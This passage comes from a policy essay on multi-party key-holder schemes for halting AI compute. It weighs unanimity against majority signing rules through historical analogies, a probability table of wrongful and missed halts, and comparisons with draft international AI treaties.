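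G7 leaders met in France that week. French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that these models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", Newsday reports. He wanted European access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington, The National (2026) reported. Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one, according to DW.

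France and Germany also used the occasion to call for more European AI, according to Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

Some European experts wanted heavy joint investment, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder. Building an alternative would reduce Europe's dependence, but only slowly, because Europe lacks large data centers and enough power to run them.

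#### Was it a weapon or a blunder?

Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the order was "inaugurating an era" in which the United States would use its AI as a weapon against traditional allies. On this view, the motive for the first cut-off hardly matters, because Washington had shown that it could remove a leading model from foreign users in an evening. The parties to every later negotiation would know that it might do so again.

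Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks European fears of a kill switch are overblown. Reiners describes the order to stop serving customers as a knee-jerk response to a supposed security flaw, made with the only tool officials had. A government that wanted to coerce its allies would have better ways than cutting off the customers of one of its own most profitable companies.

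The details mostly support Reiners on the motive. The order shut out Americans as well as Europeans, and there is no report that Washington asked European governments for anything in return for lifting it. The controls ended after Anthropic improved its safeguards and promised the government earlier access to new models, computing power for research and more information about misuse. Some of those promises built on existing work, but the concessions came from Anthropic, not Europe. Another Fortune (2026) report suggested that the real dispute may have been between the Trump administration and the company.

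Renda's concern still holds, because even a clumsy order can reveal a usable power. Reiners reports that the EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, later went to Washington to sign up to an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. His main request was guaranteed access to advanced chips and models, which he did not get.

The United States acted alone rather than as one of several key holders. It targeted two models from one company and could have exempted some users, as it later did. Foreign customers could switch to other American models or to Chinese ones, which reportedly did most of what Fable did, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Switching would not help under Buterin's rule, because Chinese models running on covered chips would stop too. A key holder also could not exempt its own country's covered chips.

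Even so, 18 days without two models encouraged governments to look for alternatives. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes an EU package to reduce reliance on American technology, and cites the order as one reason Europeans see the United States as unreliable. A week without any covered chips would presumably cause a much stronger reaction. Even one failed attempt at extortion might persuade many governments to build chips without the signing component, and the world would gradually lose its ability to halt AI compute.

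### A trade court without judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) lost its appeals court, the Appellate Body, because one member kept blocking appointments to vacant seats. Independent panels hear trade disputes first, and the losing country can then appeal to it. The Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three judges for each case. Any WTO member can block an appointment by objecting.

The United States complained that the judges exceeded their powers, missed deadlines and treated their past rulings as binding. It blocked all new appointments from 2017. In autumn 2019, New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted reforms to meet many of the American complaints, but the United States said they did not go far enough. On December 10, two of the last three judges finished their terms, and the court could no longer take new appeals. More than 100 members have since asked to start choosing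 judges, and the United States has refused each time.

The refusal helps any country that loses a case, because the country can keep the panel's ruling from taking effect by appealing to a court with no judges. In November 2022, for instance, the EU won a ruling against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. Indonesia appealed the next month, and the case stalled.

Other members built a substitute. WTO rules already allowed two countries to settle a dispute by arbitration, so in April 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, agreeing in advance to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025.

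By mid-2025, the arrangement covered 57 WTO members, counting the EU and its 27 states separately, and about 57 percent of world trade. It had produced only two appeal rulings, one on Colombian duties on frozen fries and one on Chinese court orders in patent disputes. Its existence may have led other countries to settle or accept a panel's ruling, so its effect probably goes beyond those two cases.

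The United States, India and Indonesia had not joined, so the arrangement could not stop them from appealing to the empty court. The EU responded in 2021 by changing its law so that it can impose trade penalties without waiting for the appeal if a country blocks a ruling this way and refuses arbitration. The members that joined kept most of the functions of a working court among themselves, but they had to rely on retaliation against countries that stayed out.

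### One deputy's veto in Poland

Under the liberum veto, or "free veto", a single deputy in the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth could end a session of parliament, the Sejm, and cancel everything it had passed. The veto grew out of the idea that all nobles were equal and that none should have to obey a law they had rejected.

In 1652, Władysław Siciński became the first deputy to break up a session of the Sejm alone, by refusing to let it continue past its time limit. Like a key holder, he stopped something that could not continue without his consent. Between 1573 and 1763, about 150 sessions met and roughly a third passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. Under Augustus III, king from 1733 to 1763, only the session of 1736 succeeded.

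Foreign governments soon saw that they could keep the Commonwealth weak cheaply, by bribing one deputy to use his veto rather than bribing a majority. In 1744, when the Sejm was considering a larger army, one deputy confessed in the chamber to accepting a Prussian bribe. The session broke up, and the army stayed small. Russia and Prussia had agreed in 1720 to protect the Polish constitution, including the veto, from reform.

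Polish nobles could get around a single deputy's veto by forming a confederation, a sworn association with a declared purpose, because a Sejm that met under a confederation decided by majority. The confederated Sejm of 1764 passed financial and military reforms that one deputy could otherwise have stopped. Russia then used troops and pressure to limit further changes.

A confederation could serve the Commonwealth's enemies too. In 1773, Russia, Prussia and Austria had the Sejm meet as a confederation so that no patriot could veto the treaty approving their seizure of almost a third of the country. A later confederated Sejm abolished the liberum veto in the constitution of May 3, 1791, but Russia invaded the following year. By 1795, the three neighbors had divided what remained.

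The veto helped outsiders block reforms for more than a century, but a small army and powerful nobles who often preferred a weak king also contributed to the Commonwealth's destruction. The bypass worked only when someone could organize a majority and protect it from foreign armies.

### Why chips would be harder to bypass

Governments that wanted trade appeals could hire arbitrators, and Polish nobles could swear an oath and start voting by majority. The EU found a legal basis for keeping Russian assets frozen without a unanimous vote. These methods worked because the people who carried out the decisions accepted a new procedure.

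A covered chip would still need the third signature, so neither a new voting rule nor a ruling that the refusal was invalid would restart it. Governments might also fail to agree on such a ruling, as they have over the Iran snapback.

Willing governments could agree to make different chips, which is the nearest equivalent to the trade arrangement. This would take months or years, whereas the trade arrangement required only an agreement and office space for the arbitrators. For chips already in data centers, a bypass would have to exist before the dispute began. For example, a manufacturer might keep the ability to install new software that checks for only two signatures.

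That would give the manufacturer authority over the scheme. Nvidia is an American company, so Washington could press it to release the update, whether one holder was demanding a lower tariff or all three had stopped the chips because of a dangerous American military project.

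## Rules that weaken a single holder's power, and what they cost

Governments would have to limit holdout power when they write the signing rule, because a bypass for the chips has to exist before a dispute begins. They could require signatures from only some of the holders, or keep requiring all of them and change what happens when one is missing. Either way, making it harder for a greedy holder to stop the chips may also make it harder for an honest one.

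### Two costs of requiring consent

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared voting rules in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In one chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they consider how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts.

Each member faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm they expect from other people's decisions. These fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because nobody willingly approves a decision that hurts them. Decision-making costs are the time, effort and opportunities lost in reaching agreement, and these rise as more members have to agree. If C(k) is the external cost and D(k) the decision-making cost when k members must agree, the best rule is the k that minimizes C(k) + D(k).

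D(k) rises most steeply near unanimity. A group that needs only some of its members can replace anyone who asks for too much, but if it needs everyone, each member can try to claim the whole benefit of the agreement. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where 20 percent of nearby property owners can block a change to the permitted use of a plot. A developer there needs the consent of 80 percent of the owners, which is much easier to get than the consent of all of them.

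Buchanan and Tullock expect people to put up with long, difficult bargaining when a bad decision could severely harm them, for example by taking their property. An AI catastrophe would be worse, which seems to favor a strict rule for running the chips.

But unanimity protects people only if failing to agree leaves them no worse off. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge in *The Rule of Unanimity* that failing to act together can also have an external cost, because people miss out on a benefit. Under Buterin's rule, failing to agree would mean losing the chips.

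The 3-of-3 rule requires unanimity to run the chips but lets any one holder stop them. Buchanan and Tullock treat a rule that lets any one member act for the whole group as the extreme case, with the highest external costs. Suppose any resident could order repairs to their own street at the whole town's expense. Each resident would get most of the benefit for a fraction of the cost, so the town would repair its streets far too often. A key holder would likewise bear only part of the loss if stopping the chips cost it 2 and everyone else 10.

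No signing rule can fully protect every holder, because if one wants the chips on and another wants them off, one of them has to lose. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, Rae (1975) argues more generally that people cannot escape being vulnerable to the authority of others, and that a universal right of consent is impossible.

### Why a designer might still require every signature

A holder that stops the chips by mistake can sign again the following week. Some of the harm would be permanent, for instance if a hospital patient died because a system was down, but most users would recover. If failing to halt might lead to human extinction, which nobody could reverse, it makes sense to accept many unnecessary halts to avoid a missed one.

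The 3-of-3 rule also helps when a government has captured two of the three holders. The third could still stop a dangerous military project alone, even if only it had evidence of the danger. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the captured pair could keep the chips running.

Buterin's rule therefore gives control to the most cautious holder. Aarne and Petrie point out that their own scheme for updating chip rules gives it to the approver most willing to take risks, who can block a new restriction because all the approvers have to sign it. Adding approvers makes this worse.

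They also mention a possible argument for letting some approvers demand concessions in return for their approval. This leverage could force the others to share the benefits of AI more fairly or accept higher safety standards. It might, but approvers could use it just as effectively to win something unrelated, such as a tariff cut.

### Comparing wrongful and missed halts

We can compare rules by how often they would halt the chips in a real danger and how often they would do so without one. Suppose for now that the holders decide independently, and that each refuses to sign with probability 0.6 when a danger justifies a halt and with probability 0.01 when none does. The 0.01 covers both honest mistakes and attempts at extortion.

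Under a 3-of-3 rule, the chips keep running only if all three holders sign. When there is a danger, all three sign with probability 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, so the rule halts the chips in 93.6 percent of dangers. In calm times, all three sign with probability 0.99³, so about 3.0 percent of decisions produce a wrongful halt.

Under a 2-of-3 rule, a halt requires at least two holders to refuse. The chance of this is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 64.8 percent, when there is a danger, and about 0.03 percent in calm times. Wrongful halts become about 100 times rarer, but the share of dangers that the rule misses rises from 6.4 to 35.2 percent.

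The table adds some larger groups. The last column uses figures from the earlier example of safety as a pretext, where a real danger arises in 0.2 percent of weeks, a missed halt does 1,000 units of harm and a wrongful halt does 10.

| Rule | Dangers that lead to a halt | Calm decisions that lead to a halt | Average harm per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 93.6% | 3.0% | 0.42 |
| 2-of-3 | 64.8% | 0.03% | 0.71 |
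| 5-of-5 | 99.0% | 4.9% | 0.51 |
| 4-of-5 | 91.3% | 0.10% | 0.18 |
| 5-of-6 | 95.9% | 0.15% | 0.10 |

If governments could have only three holders, Buterin's choice would be reasonable. The 3-of-3 rule does less harm than the 2-of-3 rule as long as a missed halt is at least 51 times as bad as a wrongful one, and here it is 100 times as bad. But with a decision every week, the chance of at least one wrongful halt in a calm year would be about 79 percent under the 3-of-3 rule, compared with 1.5 percent under the 2-of-3 rule.

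Adding two holders and letting the chips run with any four of the five signatures is better than making either change alone. This 4-of-5 rule catches almost as many dangers as the 3-of-3 rule and lowers the chance of a wrongful halt in a calm year to 5 percent. A 5-of-6 rule misses fewer dangers than the 3-of-3 rule and causes about a twentieth as many wrongful halts.

The larger groups are also harder to capture. A government that wanted to keep the chips running despite a danger would need three compliant holders under a 3-of-3 rule, four under 4-of-5 and five under 5-of-6. An outsider who wanted to stop the chips would need one holder under 3-of-3 and two under the others.

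These results depend on how alert the holders are. If each refused in only 30 percent of dangerous cases, the 3-of-3 rule would catch 65.7 percent of them and the 4-of-5 rule only 47.2 percent. Matching the 3-of-3 rule would then take seven holders, with any two able to stop the chips. The new holders also have to be as good as the original ones. If the original three refuse in 60 percent of dangerous cases and two less competent newcomers in 30 percent, the 4-of-5 rule catches about 80 percent.

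Starting a halt is also easier than maintaining one. If three holders each decided afresh every week, with the same 0.6 chance of refusing, a 3-of-3 rule would have only about a 3 percent chance of keeping the chips off for 52 weeks in a row. Real holders would change their minds less often, but a long pause might still need a separate rule for restarting the chips.

### Holders that act together

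Suppose two of five holders always make the same decision, perhaps because the same government funds both. Under a 4-of-5 rule, these two can stop the chips on their own, so a single decision is again enough to cause a halt. Wrongful halts rise from 0.10 to 1.03 percent of calm decisions, and the share of dangers that lead to a halt falls from 91.3 to 85.9 percent.

Holders who aren't allies might still rely on the same intelligence reports. If all of them did, they might make the same decision half of the time and decide independently the other half. The 3-of-3 rule would then catch 76.8 percent of dangers and the 4-of-5 rule 75.6 percent, and they would cause wrongful halts in 2.0 and 0.5 percent of calm decisions, respectively. If the holders always made the same decision, every rule in the table would catch 60 percent of dangers and cause wrongful halts in 1 percent of calm decisions.

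The number of independent judgments in the scheme therefore matters more than the number of keys, and may be smaller. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state with several votes would make its representatives vote as a bloc. They suggest giving smaller states one joint vote, which could add a separate interest.

Powerful states may also refuse to join a scheme in which they have no veto. Aarne and Petrie warn that other states could combine to pass rules against a state without one, such as a limit on a type of chip that it uses more than anyone else. This worry is weaker under all-or-nothing signing, because the holders could not single out one country's covered chips. A state might still want the power to stop everyone's chips whenever it felt threatened.

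### How bond contracts dealt with holdouts

Governments have already replaced unanimous consent with a large majority vote in their own bond contracts. When a country cannot repay its bonds, it usually asks bondholders to accept less. Until 2003, most government bonds under New York law required every affected holder to agree. Any holder could refuse, let the others take a loss and then demand full payment.

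Argentina defaulted on about $80 billion of bonds in 2001. In 2005 and 2010, it offered to exchange them for new bonds worth much less, and the holders of about 93 percent of the debt accepted. NML Capital, part of the hedge fund Elliott Management, had bought old bonds cheaply and sued for the full amount. In 2012, Thomas Griesa, a federal judge in New York, barred Argentina from paying the holders of the new bonds unless it also paid the holdouts in full.

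This order gave the holdouts something close to a key holder's power, since they could stop payments to people who had already reached a deal. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 rather than pay them. A new government settled in 2016, and the four main holdout funds received about $4.65 billion.

A collective action clause lets a specified majority of bondholders change the payment terms for everyone, including those who object. Bonds under English law had long included such clauses. In 2003, after Argentina's default had started a debate about holdouts, Mexico helped make them standard in New York by issuing a bond whose terms the holders of 75 percent could change.

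The early clauses applied to one bond issue at a time, so an investor could block a deal by buying just over a quarter of a small issue. When Greece restructured its debts in 2012, holdouts defeated the offer in about half of its foreign-law issues, and Greece paid them in full.

In 2014, while Argentina was losing in court, a bond industry association published stronger clauses, which the International Monetary Fund endorsed. One version lets the holders of 75 percent of the debt across several issues bind all the holders, as long as everyone gets the same offer. Another requires approval from the holders of two-thirds of the debt across all the issues and more than half of the debt in each.

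Argentina and Ecuador used collective action clauses in 2020. Holders of about 93.5 percent of Argentina's eligible foreign-law debt accepted its offer, almost the same share as in 2010, but this time the clauses bound enough of the remaining holders to raise the amount exchanged to 99 percent. The negotiations took months, compared with almost 15 years for the dispute over the 2001 default. Ukraine also used the clauses in 2024 to restructure about $20 billion of debt.

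Some creditors can still hold out. Hamilton Reserve Bank bought more than a quarter of a Sri Lankan bond with one of the older clauses and sued for full payment in 2022. In 2020, creditors objected to Argentina's plan to decide after the vote which bond issues to count together, because a government could then choose the grouping that gave it a majority. They won limits on the practice.

This is good evidence that moving from unanimity to a majority of about 75 percent can weaken holdouts without preventing deals. A 4-of-5 rule would require a similar share. But the bond cases are not evidence about missed halts, because a bondholder who refuses an offer is only protecting their own money. Two key holders could also make a pact more easily than an investor could buy a quarter of a country's debt.

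### Giving the parties more time

Governments could keep the 3-of-3 rule but lengthen the validity period. A permission that lasted 13 weeks would cut deadlines from 52 a year to four. As with the EU's longer sanctions renewals, each concession would put off the next dispute for longer. Accidents would also have fewer chances to stop the chips.

However, a 13-week permission is worth 13 times as much as a weekly one, so the holder would bargain less often but have more to sell each time. In the example with one holder, where the users pay 4 for a week, Nash's formula would give a price of 52 for 13 weeks, which is still 4 per week.

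The loss of safety is easier to measure. If a danger appeared at a random time, the holders would wait an average of six and a half weeks, and at most 13, for the chips to stop. They could not shorten the wait by sending a separate order to stop, because owners could block it.

Aarne and Petrie would let the holders choose a different period each time. For their rule updates, they suggest about a month at first, so that engineers can fix early bugs, then longer periods as the software matures. They would shorten the period again if AI began to develop much faster.

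A grace period would keep the weekly deadline but let the chips run for, say, four more weeks after a holder refused. This would give engineers time to fix a fault and governments time to negotiate. But a holder that loses 2 a week from a halt would lose nothing during the grace period, so even a small chance of a concession would make refusing worthwhile.

The designers could recover some of the lost safety by applying the grace period only when a single holder refused. If two or more refused, the chips would stop at the next deadline. With the same probabilities as before, 64.8 percent of dangers would lead to a halt at the next deadline, and another 28.8 percent to a halt four weeks later. Whether the later halt came too late would depend on how fast the danger developed.

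An override would let one holder stop the chips immediately, but after four weeks the other two could restart them without its signature. An honest holder would have time to persuade one of the others while the chips were stopped. Suppose an inspection during those four weeks had a 50 percent chance of convincing each of the other two, independently. Then at least one would join the first holder 75 percent of the time, and a lasting halt would follow in 86.4 percent of dangers.

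An override would also limit what a holder could charge. A four-week halt costs the users 40 and the holder 8, so Nash's formula gives a payment of 16. If each holder could halt compute only once a year, it could get 16 a year instead of 208 (4 a week). Without that yearly limit, it could start a new halt as soon as the first one ended.

With an override, two captured holders could wait four weeks and then restart a dangerous project, whereas under the 4-of-5 rule a government would need to capture four. An override also creates a second kind of permission that someone might sign secretly for a few favored users, so the chips would need proof that the holders had published it.

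### Stopping less than everything

Buchanan and Tullock argue that people gain less from stubborn bargaining when they can settle a large question in small steps. A full halt is a single large step. If one refusal only slowed every chip to half speed, the users would lose 5 a week, the holder would lose 1, and the payment under Nash's formula would fall from 4 to 2.

But the holder would also lose less by carrying out its threat. If it wanted a concession worth 10 and would lose 1 instead of 2 by refusing for a week, refusing would be worthwhile whenever its chance of success was above 10 percent, rather than 20. Governments might therefore face smaller demands more often.

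Half speed would fall far short of the 90 to 99 percent cut that Buterin wants in an emergency. One compromise would slow the chips to half speed after one refusal and to 1 percent after two. Another would slow them further each week until they had almost stopped, though this would help little against a danger that developed within days.

Aarne and Petrie suggest treating chips for AI research differently from chips that run finished models, especially in critical systems. Research chips would stop if any approver refused, while the others could fall back on basic rules that prevented research. Hospitals and banks could then keep their AI services, so a holdout could demand much less. But a finished model might itself be the danger, and the basic rules would be hard to build.

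#### Separate signatures by region

The holders could also sign a separate permission for each region. If all three still had to sign for every region, a holder based in Europe could stop American chips and leave European ones running. It would lose almost nothing itself, so its threat would be more believable than if its refusal stopped chips everywhere.

If each region had its own key holder instead, no holder could stop another region's chips. This would remove most of a holder's power over foreign governments, but also any single holder's ability to halt AI compute worldwide. A region that halted alone would fall behind the others, so it might be reluctant to halt even in real danger.

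Both versions bring back the exemptions that Buterin hoped to rule out in *d/acc*, since an army could demand to be a region of its own. They would also require a way to verify each chip's location. Aarne and Petrie describe a lock that disables a chip unless it can verify that it is close to an authorized server. Whoever owned the servers would then have some control over where chips could run.

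### Published reasons and replacement keys

Governments could require a holder to publish its reasons for a halt, even though the chips cannot check them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a possible model. The draft would allow a country to sabotage or attack another's AI facilities as a last resort. The country would have to explain publicly what it was protecting against and which activities it was targeting, state the conditions under which it would stop, and promise to stop once they were met.

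If a key holder that refused to sign had to explain why publicly, the most useful part of the explanation would be its conditions for signing again, because the holder would find it embarrassing to add others later. This rule would not affect how often the chips stopped in a real danger, as long as the holder could refuse first and explain within, say, a week. But the evidence might be secret, and publishing it could teach others how to build the same dangerous system. The UN debates on vetoes also suggest that a determined government can tolerate the embarrassment.

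The chips would also need a way to accept a replacement key if a fire destroyed a holder's key or member states dissolved the holder. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that accept a rule change only if enough of the designated parties have authorized it, and notes that such a change could alter who has to authorize later ones.

The rule for replacing a key matters as much as the rule for running the chips. If two of the three holders could replace the third's key, they could remove any holder that refused to sign, and the scheme would in effect be 2-of-3. If all three had to agree, a holdout could block its own replacement, and nobody could replace a lost key.

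A waiting period might help. For example, the other holders could replace a key after it had gone unused for six months. But Buterin's soft pause lasts one to two years, so a holder that was deliberately keeping the chips off would look the same as one that had lost its key. The refusing holder could prove it still had its key by regularly signing a statement of refusal. The chips couldn't rely on these statements, because their owners would not pass them on, but the people who approved the replacement could.

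Ideally, the hardware would limit what future rules could do. Petrie and colleagues report that the original idea for their guarantees, from the researcher David Dalrymple, included such limits. They concluded that key parts of his idea were probably infeasible, technically and politically, at least in early versions. Until the hardware sets such limits, whoever can authorize an update to the chips can also change who holds power over them.

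### What draft AI treaties choose

Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason for a group to make every kind of decision by the same rule. In most draft AI treaties, likewise, the parties that can stop AI work are different from those that can let it continue.

The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would create an international agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no vetoes, and most decisions would need a simple majority. The agency could pause a training run until it thought continuing was safe. It could also require owners to switch off chips whose use it could not verify.

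Developers would need the agency's permission for medium-sized training runs. Buterin's rule treats silence as a refusal, but this one would count 30 days of silence as approval unless the agency asked for more time, so an agency that was merely slow or short of staff would not stop anyone's work.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, reuses much of this text but replaces the council with one that initially has only two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree on every new decision, and either could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve medium-sized training runs in writing, so a run would now be blocked if either side didn't reply.

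Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who presented the proposal at a 2026 conference, argue that an agreement is most flexible when few parties must consent to changes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likewise leaves changes to the council's members. Bargaining should be easier if only two governments hold vetoes than if every member country does, but each of the two would have a great deal of power.

The head of the technical body could tighten the limits on training immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The technical body could also pause a training run, and only it could allow the run to resume. But the agreement does not exempt pauses from the veto, so a government might be able to overturn a pause that affected its own project. Buterin's rule would be much safer in that situation, because neither government could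 restart the chips alone.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) focuses on how limits should end. Finke looked at eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. He recommends five-year limits on AI training, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing them. The parties would have to agree to these conditions; otherwise, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end.

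| Draft | Who can stop AI work | Who must agree before it continues | What happens in a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | The agency | The agency, under a council that decides by majority | The agency's silence approves medium-sized training runs |
| MIRI agreement | The technical body, or either country's inspectors before a run starts | The technical body after a pause; both countries' inspectors for a new run | New medium-sized runs wait, and existing models stay in use |
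| Finke | The treaty sets limits from the start | All parties, or possibly a smaller group | The limits end after five years unless the parties extend them |
| Buterin | Any one of three bodies | All three bodies | Every covered chip stops |

The two governments in the MIRI agreement have vetoes as strong as those in Buterin's scheme, but would find them harder to use for extortion. If one refused to approve a new training run, people could keep using existing AI models, so the other government would lose an improvement rather than a service that its hospitals and companies relied on. The drawback is that the agreement has no quick way for one party to stop a dangerous model that is already in use.

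Finke's proposal has the opposite default to Buterin's, so a party that wanted to end the limits could refuse every proposal for relaxing them and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests that the agreement could name a smaller group of signatories whose consent would be enough to relax the limits, to reduce the risk of deadlock. He also warns against making the end of the limits depend on a particular state joining a global AI project, because that state could then keep the limits in force by staying out.

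Finke would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data center has taken about that long, so the remaining countries could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Under Buterin's rule, a body that withdrew would stop signing, so the others would have to replace its key before the notice ran out or the chips would stop.
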